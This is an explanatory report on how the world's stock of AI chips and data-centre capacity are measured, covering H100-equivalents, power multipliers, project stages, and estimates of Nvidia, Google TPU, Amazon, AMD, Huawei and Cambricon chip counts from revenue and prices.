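# The world's stock of AI chips, and announced versus energised data-centre capacity

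## What is counted: chips, megawatts and training runs

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Developers use them for training, which produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. The chips are installed in servers, which are housed in data centres. The largest data centre now has a capacity of just over a gigawatt, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compares to the power needs of a city like San Diego.

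AI chips are counted in H100-equivalents, electrical capacity is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and training runs are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication. These units are used to answer three separate questions: how much hardware exists, how much of the capacity that companies announce has electricity, and whether the world's supply of chips is growing as fast as the largest training run. Every conversion between the units requires an assumption.

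Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from company accounts and press reports, and data-centre capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. The two datasets overlap a little. For example, the figures for the chips xAI owns are based on the analysis of its data centres. Epoch AI excludes such overlaps when it uses one dataset to fill gaps in the other. Even so, agreement between the two counts is weaker confirmation than agreement between counts by two organisations working independently.

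### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure total computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated peak speed. It uses the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

*H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)*

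One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak computing speed of one H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Nvidia's specification lists the H100 at 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the chip reaches that rate only if many of the numbers it multiplies are zeros in a regular pattern that the hardware can skip (called sparsity). Most AI work has no such pattern, so Epoch AI halves the figure to get the dense rate. Sparse and dense figures are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's new inference chip, Jalapeño, at 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia generation, at 10 × 10¹⁵. The formula converts these to 1.7 and 5.1 H100e. But the Blackwell figure appears to be the sparse one, and the dense value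 would be about half, or 2.5 H100e.

Product names can also lead to miscounts. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, a report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, but a literal reading could give a far larger number.

A computer can store each number in a model with more or fewer bits, and fewer bits mean faster arithmetic at lower precision. H100e compares chips by their 8-bit speed because, as Epoch AI understands it, the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. The choice seldom changes the ranking of chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, which leaves the ratios between chips unchanged. Jalapeño is an exception, with a 4-bit rate of 13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, nearly four times its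 8-bit rate. Compared with Blackwell Ultra's dense rates, it is about two-thirds as fast in 8-bit arithmetic and nearly nine-tenths as fast in 4-bit. If more designers build chips for low-precision inference, H100e will understate what those chips can do at that job.

### What a paper specification leaves out

A chip's speed in use depends partly on how quickly data reaches it. Memory has to hold the model and deliver it fast enough, and when a model is spread over many chips, the links between them (the interconnect) have to carry the intermediate results. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an investor's essay, relays measurements of this effect by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Running the model DeepSeek R1, a B200 served 941 tokens (word fragments) per second in a standard server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack that links 72. Software can matter even more. According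 to the same essay, AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on one model between February and May, after three changes to an open-source program. Neither chip's H100e reflects these differences in speed.

One could instead count memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read from their memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites 4.1-fold yearly growth in the bandwidth shipped with AI chips. According to the post, this count misses Groq's inference chip, which moves data about fifteen times as fast as a B200, because the count covers separate high-bandwidth memory and Groq's memory is on the chip itself.

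*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) proposed a broader measure, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. It combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips to estimate how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the reference workload comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The hardware therefore has to store and reread a lot of earlier context to process a little new text. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations fill up the chips' memory, and servers must then move cached data to slower storage or to one another without holding up the work.

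The growth rate depends heavily on the measure used. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to the AI chips sold so far and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The year runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% range for the larger figure is 4.2 to 5.1, according to the Russian report. Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The older H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. A GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product, is worth eight H200s on the index but only about two and a half in peak 8-bit arithmetic. By mid-2026 the Blackwell families made up half of the stock's peak arithmetic and about 73% of its agentic inference capacity.

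The index is itself calculated from specifications and does not account for how mature a chip's software is. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the modelled value. The growth rate of 4.6 would still hold if every chip fell short by half, but it is too high if new chips fall short by more than old ones because programmers have had less time with them. One check on one chip is not enough to tell which is the case. H100e remains the more natural unit for training, since Epoch AI chose dense 8-bit arithmetic with training in mind.

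### From a chip's rating to a site's megawatts

Electrical capacity is measured in a standard unit, but the figure depends on which equipment it includes. A chip's thermal design power is roughly the most it can draw continuously. Server power also includes the processors, memory and network cards around the chip. IT power covers all servers plus the network equipment that connects them, and facility power adds cooling, conversion losses and lighting.

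Epoch AI converts between these levels with multipliers. It multiplies server power by 1.14 to get IT power. The total multiplier from chip power to IT power, including that 1.14, is 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and Epoch AI applies the same value to servers from other makers. It then multiplies IT power by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness at full load) to get facility power. The default peak PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the few companies with very large cloud fleets, and 1.4 for everyone else.

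At 700 watts each, which is Jalapeño's rating, 100,000 chips come to 70 MW. Their servers need about 107 MW, and the IT equipment as a whole needs about 122 MW. The building needs 146 MW if a hyperscaler runs it and 171 MW otherwise, which is nearly two and a half times the figure for the chips alone. A headline that gives "a gigawatt" without specifying what it covers therefore leaves both the amount of hardware and its cost unclear. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, including the chips, and a gigawatt of facility power typically costs $30 billion.

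Data centres also use less power than their capacity. In late November 2026 Epoch AI's database held 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Such sites typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, which would put the draw of all 96 between 12 and 16 GW.

Even with the same definition of power, equal megawatts do not provide equal compute. In late November 2026, the database listed these figures for four of the largest sites. The last column is calculated by division.

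| Site (owner) | IT power | Computing capacity | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 1.27 kW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 0.81 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 0.83 kW |

New Carlisle has about 10% more IT power than Colossus 2 but about 26% less computing capacity, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium accelerators there, while SpaceXAI and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia's chips. The figures for the three sites below New Carlisle in the table are close to one another.

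These are estimates, and the errors in the two middle columns are probably not independent. Epoch AI finds that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Where it does not know how many chips a site has, it calculates the number from the IT power and the type of chip it thinks most likely. An error in the megawatts then changes both columns, and their ratio depends almost wholly on the assumed chip type. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a different figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100e. At the same power, that would be 0.63 kW per H100e, which would increase the contrast with New Carlisle.

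The ranking by power is less certain. The default ratios would put facility power at 1,244 MW for New Carlisle and 1,324 MW for Colossus 2, reversing their order. However, Epoch AI replaces the defaults where it has better evidence about a site, so the reversal may not be real.

### The stages of a project

A capacity figure in megawatts should come with a date. A data centre passes through several stages before any of its chips do useful work, and reported figures refer to different stages.

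| Stage | What has happened | Headline figures at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has named a size, and usually a place and a date | "A 2 GW campus"; most investment totals |
| Site and power secured | The developer controls the land and has a supply contract or a plan for its own power plant | Contracts that utilities report |
| Permitted | Local authorities have approved the building and its generators | Generator capacity in air-quality permits |
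| Under construction | Crews have cleared the ground and buildings are going up | Most forecasts of a site's capacity for a given year |
| Energised | A live supply, from the grid or from a plant on the site, reaches the buildings | Connected load, as grid operators count it |
| Chips installed | Servers stand in their racks | Seldom public; chip sales are the nearest substitute |
| Operational | The chips run | Current IT power and H100e of a site |

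The best-known figures mostly come from the top of the table. Requests to connect to a power grid also belong there, because a developer can join the interconnection queue, the list of requests awaiting study or approval, before it has secured anything. Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only if construction has begun and it sees a significant chance of completion, which in practice limits its forecasts to the next two or three years. The 3.7 million H100e that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion by January 2028 is one of these forecasts and does not belong in the same column as Colossus 2's present capacity.

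Sites can be delayed even after construction starts. Gigawatt-scale sites can be built in about two years, but Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Permits are good evidence of what a company intended when it applied, but companies change their plans. The backup generator capacity listed in permits often matches a site's peak load, but at the largest AI data centres it is increasingly well below it, so estimates of peak load based on it can be too low.

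Projects usually follow the order in the table, but the stages can overlap. A large campus opens building by building, so chips can be running in one part of a site before construction has begun in another. Some companies, including Microsoft, have received chips before they had the power to run them. The last three stages are the hardest to tell apart from the outside. Satellite images show roofs and cooling units, but a finished building looks much the same whether or not its servers are running, so Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a site starts up.

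Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online. When it has to guess which chips a site contains, it assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and deployment. The number of chips sold is therefore an upper limit on the number in use, and the gap depends on how quickly buildings and power become available.

### Training runs, stock and flow

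The compute that goes into one model follows from the hardware and the time spent:

*training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds*

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that the chips achieve in practice. For well-tuned work it is typically 35 to 50%, and it can drop to 10 or 20%. (It has nothing to do with the 60 to 80% of electrical capacity that a site draws on average. A chip can burn nearly its full power while it waits for data.)

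In July 2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, with all the arithmetic in 8 bits, 100,000 H100e would perform 7.9 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and finish a run of that size in 73 days. All 1,112,000 H100e of Colossus 2 would finish it in under a week, if utilisation stayed at 40% at that scale. With 16-bit arithmetic both times would double. Laboratories rarely use all their chips for one run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a million H100e could support dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

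Comparing the growth of training runs with the growth of hardware requires distinguishing stock from flow. The stock is all the capacity delivered up to a date, and the flow is what arrives in one period, usually a quarter. Epoch AI calculates the stock by adding up its quarterly sales estimates. It does not subtract retired chips because it assumes old chips are few compared with new ones. The arithmetic supports this assumption. If deliveries grow 2.5-fold every year, the last twelve months account for 60% of all capacity ever delivered, and the last two years for 84%.

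The stock of chips and chip sales can grow at different rates for a while, but the stock's growth rate moves towards that of sales. For 8-bit compute, the two rates are now close. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold in 2023, while Li's figure for the stock is 2.6-fold. The gap is wider for inference capacity. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the stock grew 4.6-fold. If a whole year's deliveries also grew 3.3-fold, the stock would grow about 3.6-fold in the following year. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown.

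The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so if the length of training runs and their utilisation stay fixed, the largest run's share of that stock doubles every year.

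## Nvidia: counting chips from revenue

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, and Epoch AI attributed over 60% of the computing power in its January 2026 count to Nvidia's products. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has shipped, so the number has to be estimated from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data describes the calculation, which starts with 2022 sales because older chips add little to the stock.

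### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue in two parts, compute and networking. The model excludes revenue from networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion (estimated) |
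| Fiscal 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2026, first three quarters | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Nvidia's compute revenue includes some software and cloud rental, which brought in about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99% of compute revenue and excludes the rest. Excluding it leaves few chips uncounted, because Nvidia's cloud service runs mostly on hardware that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back.

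The remaining revenue has to be divided among chip types. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives mention some figures when they discuss quarterly results. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Comments on earlier years are vaguer, such as that by January 2023 revenue from the H100 was "much higher" than from its predecessor, the A100. The model counts the H200 as an H100 and the B100 as a B200 because there isn't enough data to separate them. It sets sales of the L40, a weaker data-centre chip, to zero.

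Each model's revenue is then divided by its average price:

*chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price*

The quarter to 26 October 2025 makes a good worked example because Nvidia gave several of the inputs. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* lists compute revenue of $43.03 billion. Taking off 3% for software and cloud leaves $41.7 billion. Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, brought in about $2 billion and the H20, a slower Hopper chip for the Chinese market, about $50 million, according to VectorShift's page on the earnings call. The other $39.7 billion goes to Blackwell, and Nvidia put the B300's share of Blackwell at two-thirds. With the middle of each of Epoch AI's price ranges, the result is:

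| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.5 billion | $43,200 | 613,000 | 1,550,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,200 | 355,000 | 900,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $25,700 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $11,400 | 4,400 | 700 |

That comes to about 968,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's own table, scaled to the same thirteen weeks, has almost exactly the same number.

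The last column counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100e and each H20 as 0.15. The weights matter a great deal for the Chinese market. By this count, Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s between early 2024 and October 2025, but they add only about 220,000 H100e.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about four weeks after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI also has to convert its chip counts to calendar quarters. It assumes that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Its estimate of 888,000 Blackwell chips for July to September 2025 therefore uses the previous fiscal quarter's slower sales rate for the first 27 days. The assumption can put chips in the wrong quarter, but it does not change the total.

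### Where the prices come from

Nvidia does not publish price lists for these chips, and large customers negotiate their own terms. The model therefore uses a price range for each chip, based on press reports and analysts' estimates.

| Chip and year | Price range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 1.3 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 1.3 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 1.4 |
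| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 1.5 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | 1.3 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1.3 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | 1.3 |

Reported H100 prices vary more widely than these ranges. In March 2024 CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000, without distinguishing bare chips from servers. Six months later, after price cuts, the Financial Times cited a SemiAnalysis figure of $20,000 to $23,000. Epoch AI set its 2024 range higher than that, partly because of the H200, whose extra memory probably added about $4,000 to the price.

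Reuters reported H20 prices of $12,000 to $15,000 in early 2024, and a year later cited analysts who thought Nvidia had sold about a million of them in 2024 for over $12 billion. The model estimates 963,000 for that year. The close match is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the analysts' implied price of about $12,000 is also the middle of the model's price range.

Estimates of the B200's price differ somewhat depending on the method. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. A breakdown of parts puts the production cost at about $6,400, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 if Nvidia's gross margin is 75 to 80%. Most buyers get their Blackwell chips in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimates that such a rack costs $3.2 to 3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000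 per GPU. Some of the rack price pays for networking or goes to other suppliers. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000 for the chip and then widened the range at both ends, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

The B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200. At $15 per gigabyte and the same margin, that adds about $6,000 to the price. The assumed premium over the B200 in the model is 10 to 20%. Apple, which buys few AI chips, reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for B300 racks, but that price includes the rest of the rack.

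Nvidia sells some Blackwell and Hopper chips in complete servers, which makes the price per chip harder to determine. In one cost breakdown of an eight-GPU H100 server from 2023, the server sold for about 38% more than its eight GPUs. If Nvidia sold all its chips in complete servers and booked the full price as compute revenue, dividing that revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips by 38%. The real error is probably much smaller. An article from 2023 estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue, which would mean the parts around the GPUs made up less than a tenth of the total. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the other servers, and some of the parts Nvidia supplies count as networking revenue. Epoch AI doesn't adjust separately for the server premium and relies on its price ranges to cover it.

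### Huang's count of Hopper and Blackwell chips

In late 2025 Huang presented a rare count of actual shipments. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October of that year. The Blackwell figure has to be halved to compare it with other counts, because each Blackwell chip contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon) and Huang counted each die as a GPU, as he noted in small print on his slide. The usual method, which the model also uses, counts each two-die package as one chip, which gives 3 million Blackwell chips.

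| Outside China, through October 2025 | Huang | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both together | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The total number of chips agrees closely, but only because one error offsets most of the other. They offset less in H100e, since a missing Blackwell chip counts for two and a half surplus Hoppers. (The H100e row applies the model's conversion to both counts.)

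Rounding could explain the Hopper difference, but probably not the Blackwell one. The model's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell chips equals 5.1 million dies, and the head of a listed company is unlikely to round that up to 6 million in public.

The Hopper comparison is also not a fully independent test. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, according to its *Changelog*. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosed figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had been. The Hopper count agrees with Huang's partly because Epoch AI used his figure to help set the prices. The Blackwell count, which still does not match, is the more informative of the two.

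Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, which is $25,000 each. The model assigns more revenue to them, about $126 billion, and the count then depends heavily on the price:

- at $30,000 per chip, $126 billion buys 4.2 million Hoppers
- at $25,000 per chip, it buys 5 million

Changing the assumed price by one-sixth changes the count by 800,000 chips. Epoch AI prefers a price near $30,000, which gives 4.2 million chips, because Huang could have rounded that figure to 4 million but could not have rounded 5 million down that far. He must then also have rounded $126 billion to $100 billion, unless part of the $126 billion was never Hopper revenue. Some of it may have come from sales of the L40, though an analyst's forecast for 2023 put those at only $2 to 3 billion.

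A mistake in the split between generations could explain more. Moving about $18 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would reconcile both counts. It would cover the missing 460,000 Blackwell chips at the model's average price of about $39,000, and leave $108 billion for Hopper, or 4 million chips at $27,000. But that is a large correction, and Nvidia's comments on the split in 2025 were fairly specific. If the split is right, Blackwell chips must have brought in about $33,000 each, the bottom of the range for a B200. Nvidia could have sold more bare B200s and B100s than the model assumes. B100s are also slower, so the shortfall in H100e would be smaller than the table suggests. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

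### The size of the error

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for its chip counts. Across all chipmakers, the upper end of most intervals is about twice the lower end. The quarterly intervals for Nvidia are narrower, with an upper end about 1.4 times the lower end for Hopper and Blackwell, and up to 1.7 times for the A100 and H20. For Hopper and Blackwell, the price range alone has an upper end about 1.3 times its lower end, so price is the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

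The narrower intervals seem too tight for Blackwell. Their upper ends for every quarter add up to 2.97 million chips through October 2025, just short of Huang's 3 million, even though adding them this way assumes that all the errors ran in the same direction. For Hopper, the same method gives a range of 3.6 to 5.1 million, which includes his 4 million. Until there is a better check on Blackwell, it is safer to use the factor of two.

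A regular count of shipments of each chip type would be the most useful addition, and together with revenue it would also give the average price. Nvidia's occasional remarks about production help a little. According to VectorShift, Nvidia was producing about 1,000 racks a week in August 2025. At 72 chips per rack, that is 936,000 chips in thirteen weeks, close to the model's estimate of 968,000 for the quarter to October. But Nvidia expected output to rise during the quarter and also sold some Blackwell chips outside these racks, so the true number was probably higher than 936,000. It may also have been higher than the model's estimate, which would fit with Huang's count.

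Estimates of customers' purchases are another possible check, but so far a poor one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners cites the research firm Omdia, which estimated that the five hyperscalers bought 1.2 million Nvidia chips in 2024. These companies probably accounted for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which would put total Hopper sales closer to 2 million than to the model's 2.7 million. Omdia's estimate may be too low, because it put Meta's purchases at 224,000 chips, while Meta had planned to buy 340,000.

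The chip counts can also be checked against the supply of parts. This check does not depend on prices, because a B300 needs the same memory whatever the customer paid for it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates compares the counts with the supply of silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS, the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join dies and memory in one package. It allows for manufacturing time and for chips Nvidia has built but not yet sold. If the counted chips would have needed more memory than suppliers made, the count is too high. A count that is too low is harder to detect, because other companies' chips could have used the remaining memory.

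### Newer accounts and the first Rubin sales

As of July 2026, the revenue table in Epoch AI's documentation and the comparison with Huang's figures both stopped at October 2025. Li's estimates of the stock run to the second quarter of 2026, so the published comparison does not cover the most recent ones. As of June, the latest change to the Nvidia model listed in the *Changelog* was the January price revision.

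Nvidia's sales have grown a lot since then, with data-centre revenue reaching $89.0 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 2.1 times the figure of a year earlier. The same article gives $106 billion for the "Compute & Networking" segment, but that includes networking products, so it cannot be used as compute revenue in the model.

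Nearly $20 billion of the October quarter's revenue came from Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in its first quarter of production shipments. The article doesn't say how many chips that was, but if a Rubin chip costs at least as much as a B300, it was at most about 460,000. The number is probably lower, because the platform also includes Nvidia's Vera processors. On his slide, Huang also counted each Rubin chip as two GPUs, so any future figure for Rubin shipments may need to be halved too.

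The mix of products is also becoming harder to split. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* reports a forecast that Blackwell will make up over 70% of these shipments in 2026 and Hopper 7%. The forecast also includes demand for several hundred thousand of Nvidia's new LPUs, which are inference-only chips. Nvidia lists its inference accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX, and its Vera CPU among the highlights of its data-centre business. Revenue from such products is hardware revenue, so the deduction for software and cloud does not remove it. If the model treated it as GPU revenue, it would overestimate the number of GPUs.

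Nvidia's prices are also about to change. The company has been absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders at the agreed prices, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027. It plans new pricing for the following fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware, but has not said which products will cost more or by how much. If Nvidia raises its prices by 10% and the model still uses the old ones, the model's chip count will be 10% too high.

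## Google's TPUs and the world total

Nvidia sells its chips, so dividing its revenue by a price gives a count. That doesn't work for Google, which does not disclose how many TPUs it has. Until 2026 it kept them all in its own data centres, where it used them itself or rented out time on them. Epoch AI instead estimates the number of TPUs from the published revenue of Broadcom, another chip designer. Google designs the general architecture, and Broadcom turns that into a physical design, orders the manufacturing from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google.

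### From Broadcom's accounts to a number of TPUs

Each quarter Broadcom reports a single revenue figure for AI semiconductors, which covers networking chips and custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs. Its executives have put XPUs at 65 to 70% of the total. In fiscal 2024 AI semiconductors brought in $12.2 billion, including $8 to 8.5 billion from XPUs. Besides Google, the only large XPU customer that year was Meta. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it had paid Broadcom $987 million. Subtracting that leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google.

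Epoch AI estimates Google's share of 2025 XPU revenue, which totalled about $13 billion, in three ways. Google's capital spending rose by roughly 75%, and if its TPU spending rose at the same rate, it reached $12 to 13 billion. Estimates that Google accounts for 90% of XPU revenue imply about $12 billion, and analysts' own models give $11 to 13 billion. The agreement is not very surprising, since Google was by far the largest customer and the total was only about $13 billion.

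The price per chip is harder to find. Epoch AI first estimates what a TPU costs to produce, by adding up the silicon die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging and smaller items such as power delivery and testing. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

*price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)*

The TPUv7, or Ironwood, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to produce. At a cost of $5,000, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,000, a 60% margin $12,500 and a 65% margin $14,300. Uncertainty about the margin therefore affects the price more than uncertainty about the cost. In early 2024 Tan suggested that custom chips could earn about the same margin as Broadcom as a whole, which was then around 75%. Broadcom said in 2025 that custom-chip margins were below its average, and the bank UBS estimated them at 55%. When an analyst suggested 45 to 50% in 2026, Tan firmly disagreed. Epoch AI's range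 is 50 to 65%.

| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 | $12,900 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |

The last column is calculated by division. A semiconductor research firm's prices for the three older chips are close to those in the table, but it put the v7 at $8,000. Two other reports put the v7 at $12,000 and $13,000. At $8,000, the same revenue would mean 50% more v7s.

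The mix of generations is important because, as the last column also shows, a dollar spent on v6e chips buys three times as much computing power as a dollar spent on v5e chips. An error in the mix can therefore leave the number of chips nearly right but the H100e far off. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI revised its mix because experts thought Google's production lines switched to new generations faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised the number of TPUs by 5% and their computing power by 36%.

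The third quarter of 2025 shows the whole calculation. Growth rates in Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* imply AI revenue of $5.2 billion in the fiscal quarter to early August 2025 and $6.5 billion in the next. Weighting the two by days gives $6.1 billion for July to September. XPUs at 65% make up $3.9 billion of that, and Google's 90% share is $3.5 billion. Epoch AI assigns about $2.96 billion to the v6e and $0.60 billion to the v7, at prices close to those above:

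- v6e: 729,000 chips, or 677,000 H100e (90% range 522,000 to 855,000)
- v7: 51,000 chips, or 119,000 H100e (90% range 56,000 to 183,000)

The range is much wider for the v7, which had only just entered production.

### Two million H100e in one quarter

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, and the computing power doubled.

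Those figures average 2.5 H100e per chip, up from about 2.1 a quarter earlier. That is slightly more than a v7 provides, so some of the chips must have been faster. This fits CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which reports that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the next generation, the TPU 8i. Tan claimed that the 8i performs at least as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU.

A rough version of the method gives a count similar to the estimate of 800,000. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to early August 2026, and it expected $21.7 billion in the next. HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. If custom chips (XPUs) were still two-thirds of AI revenue and a TPU cost $12,000, Google bought about 720,000 chips in the quarter to early August. Applying the same assumptions to the next quarter and weighting the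 two by days gives about 870,000 for July to September. But Broadcom's guidance also covers networking, and the 8i may well cost more than a v7.

The number of TPUs had risen only about 2% from 781,000 in the third quarter of 2025, but their computing power had grown 2.5-fold.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to estimate. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom now supplies Ironwood TPUs for Anthropic as well as Google, and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* puts OpenAI's contract at 1.3 GW in 2027 and Meta's first order at 1 GW from the second half of 2027, and says two more customers expected their first shipments in late 2026. Subtracting one customer's disclosed payments, as Epoch AI did for 2024, will therefore no longer be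 enough to isolate Google's share. TPUs sold to Anthropic must also be excluded from Google's total, though they still count towards the world total.

### Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI uses a different starting point for each of the other four designers it tracks. The 2025 figures below come from applying its conversion rates to its chip counts.

| Designer | Starting point | 2025 estimate |
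|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's own count of Trainium2 chips | 740,000 H100e |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue, less an estimate for ordinary processors | 470,000 H100e (January to September) |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of shipments | 530,000 H100e |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from the annual report | 29,000 H100e |

Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million, and it cut its figure to 1.4 million in March 2026. It had reached the earlier figure by estimating that two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million Trainium2 chips, and then guessing what share of the total that was. The two campuses probably held nearly three-quarters of the total, a larger share than Epoch AI had guessed.

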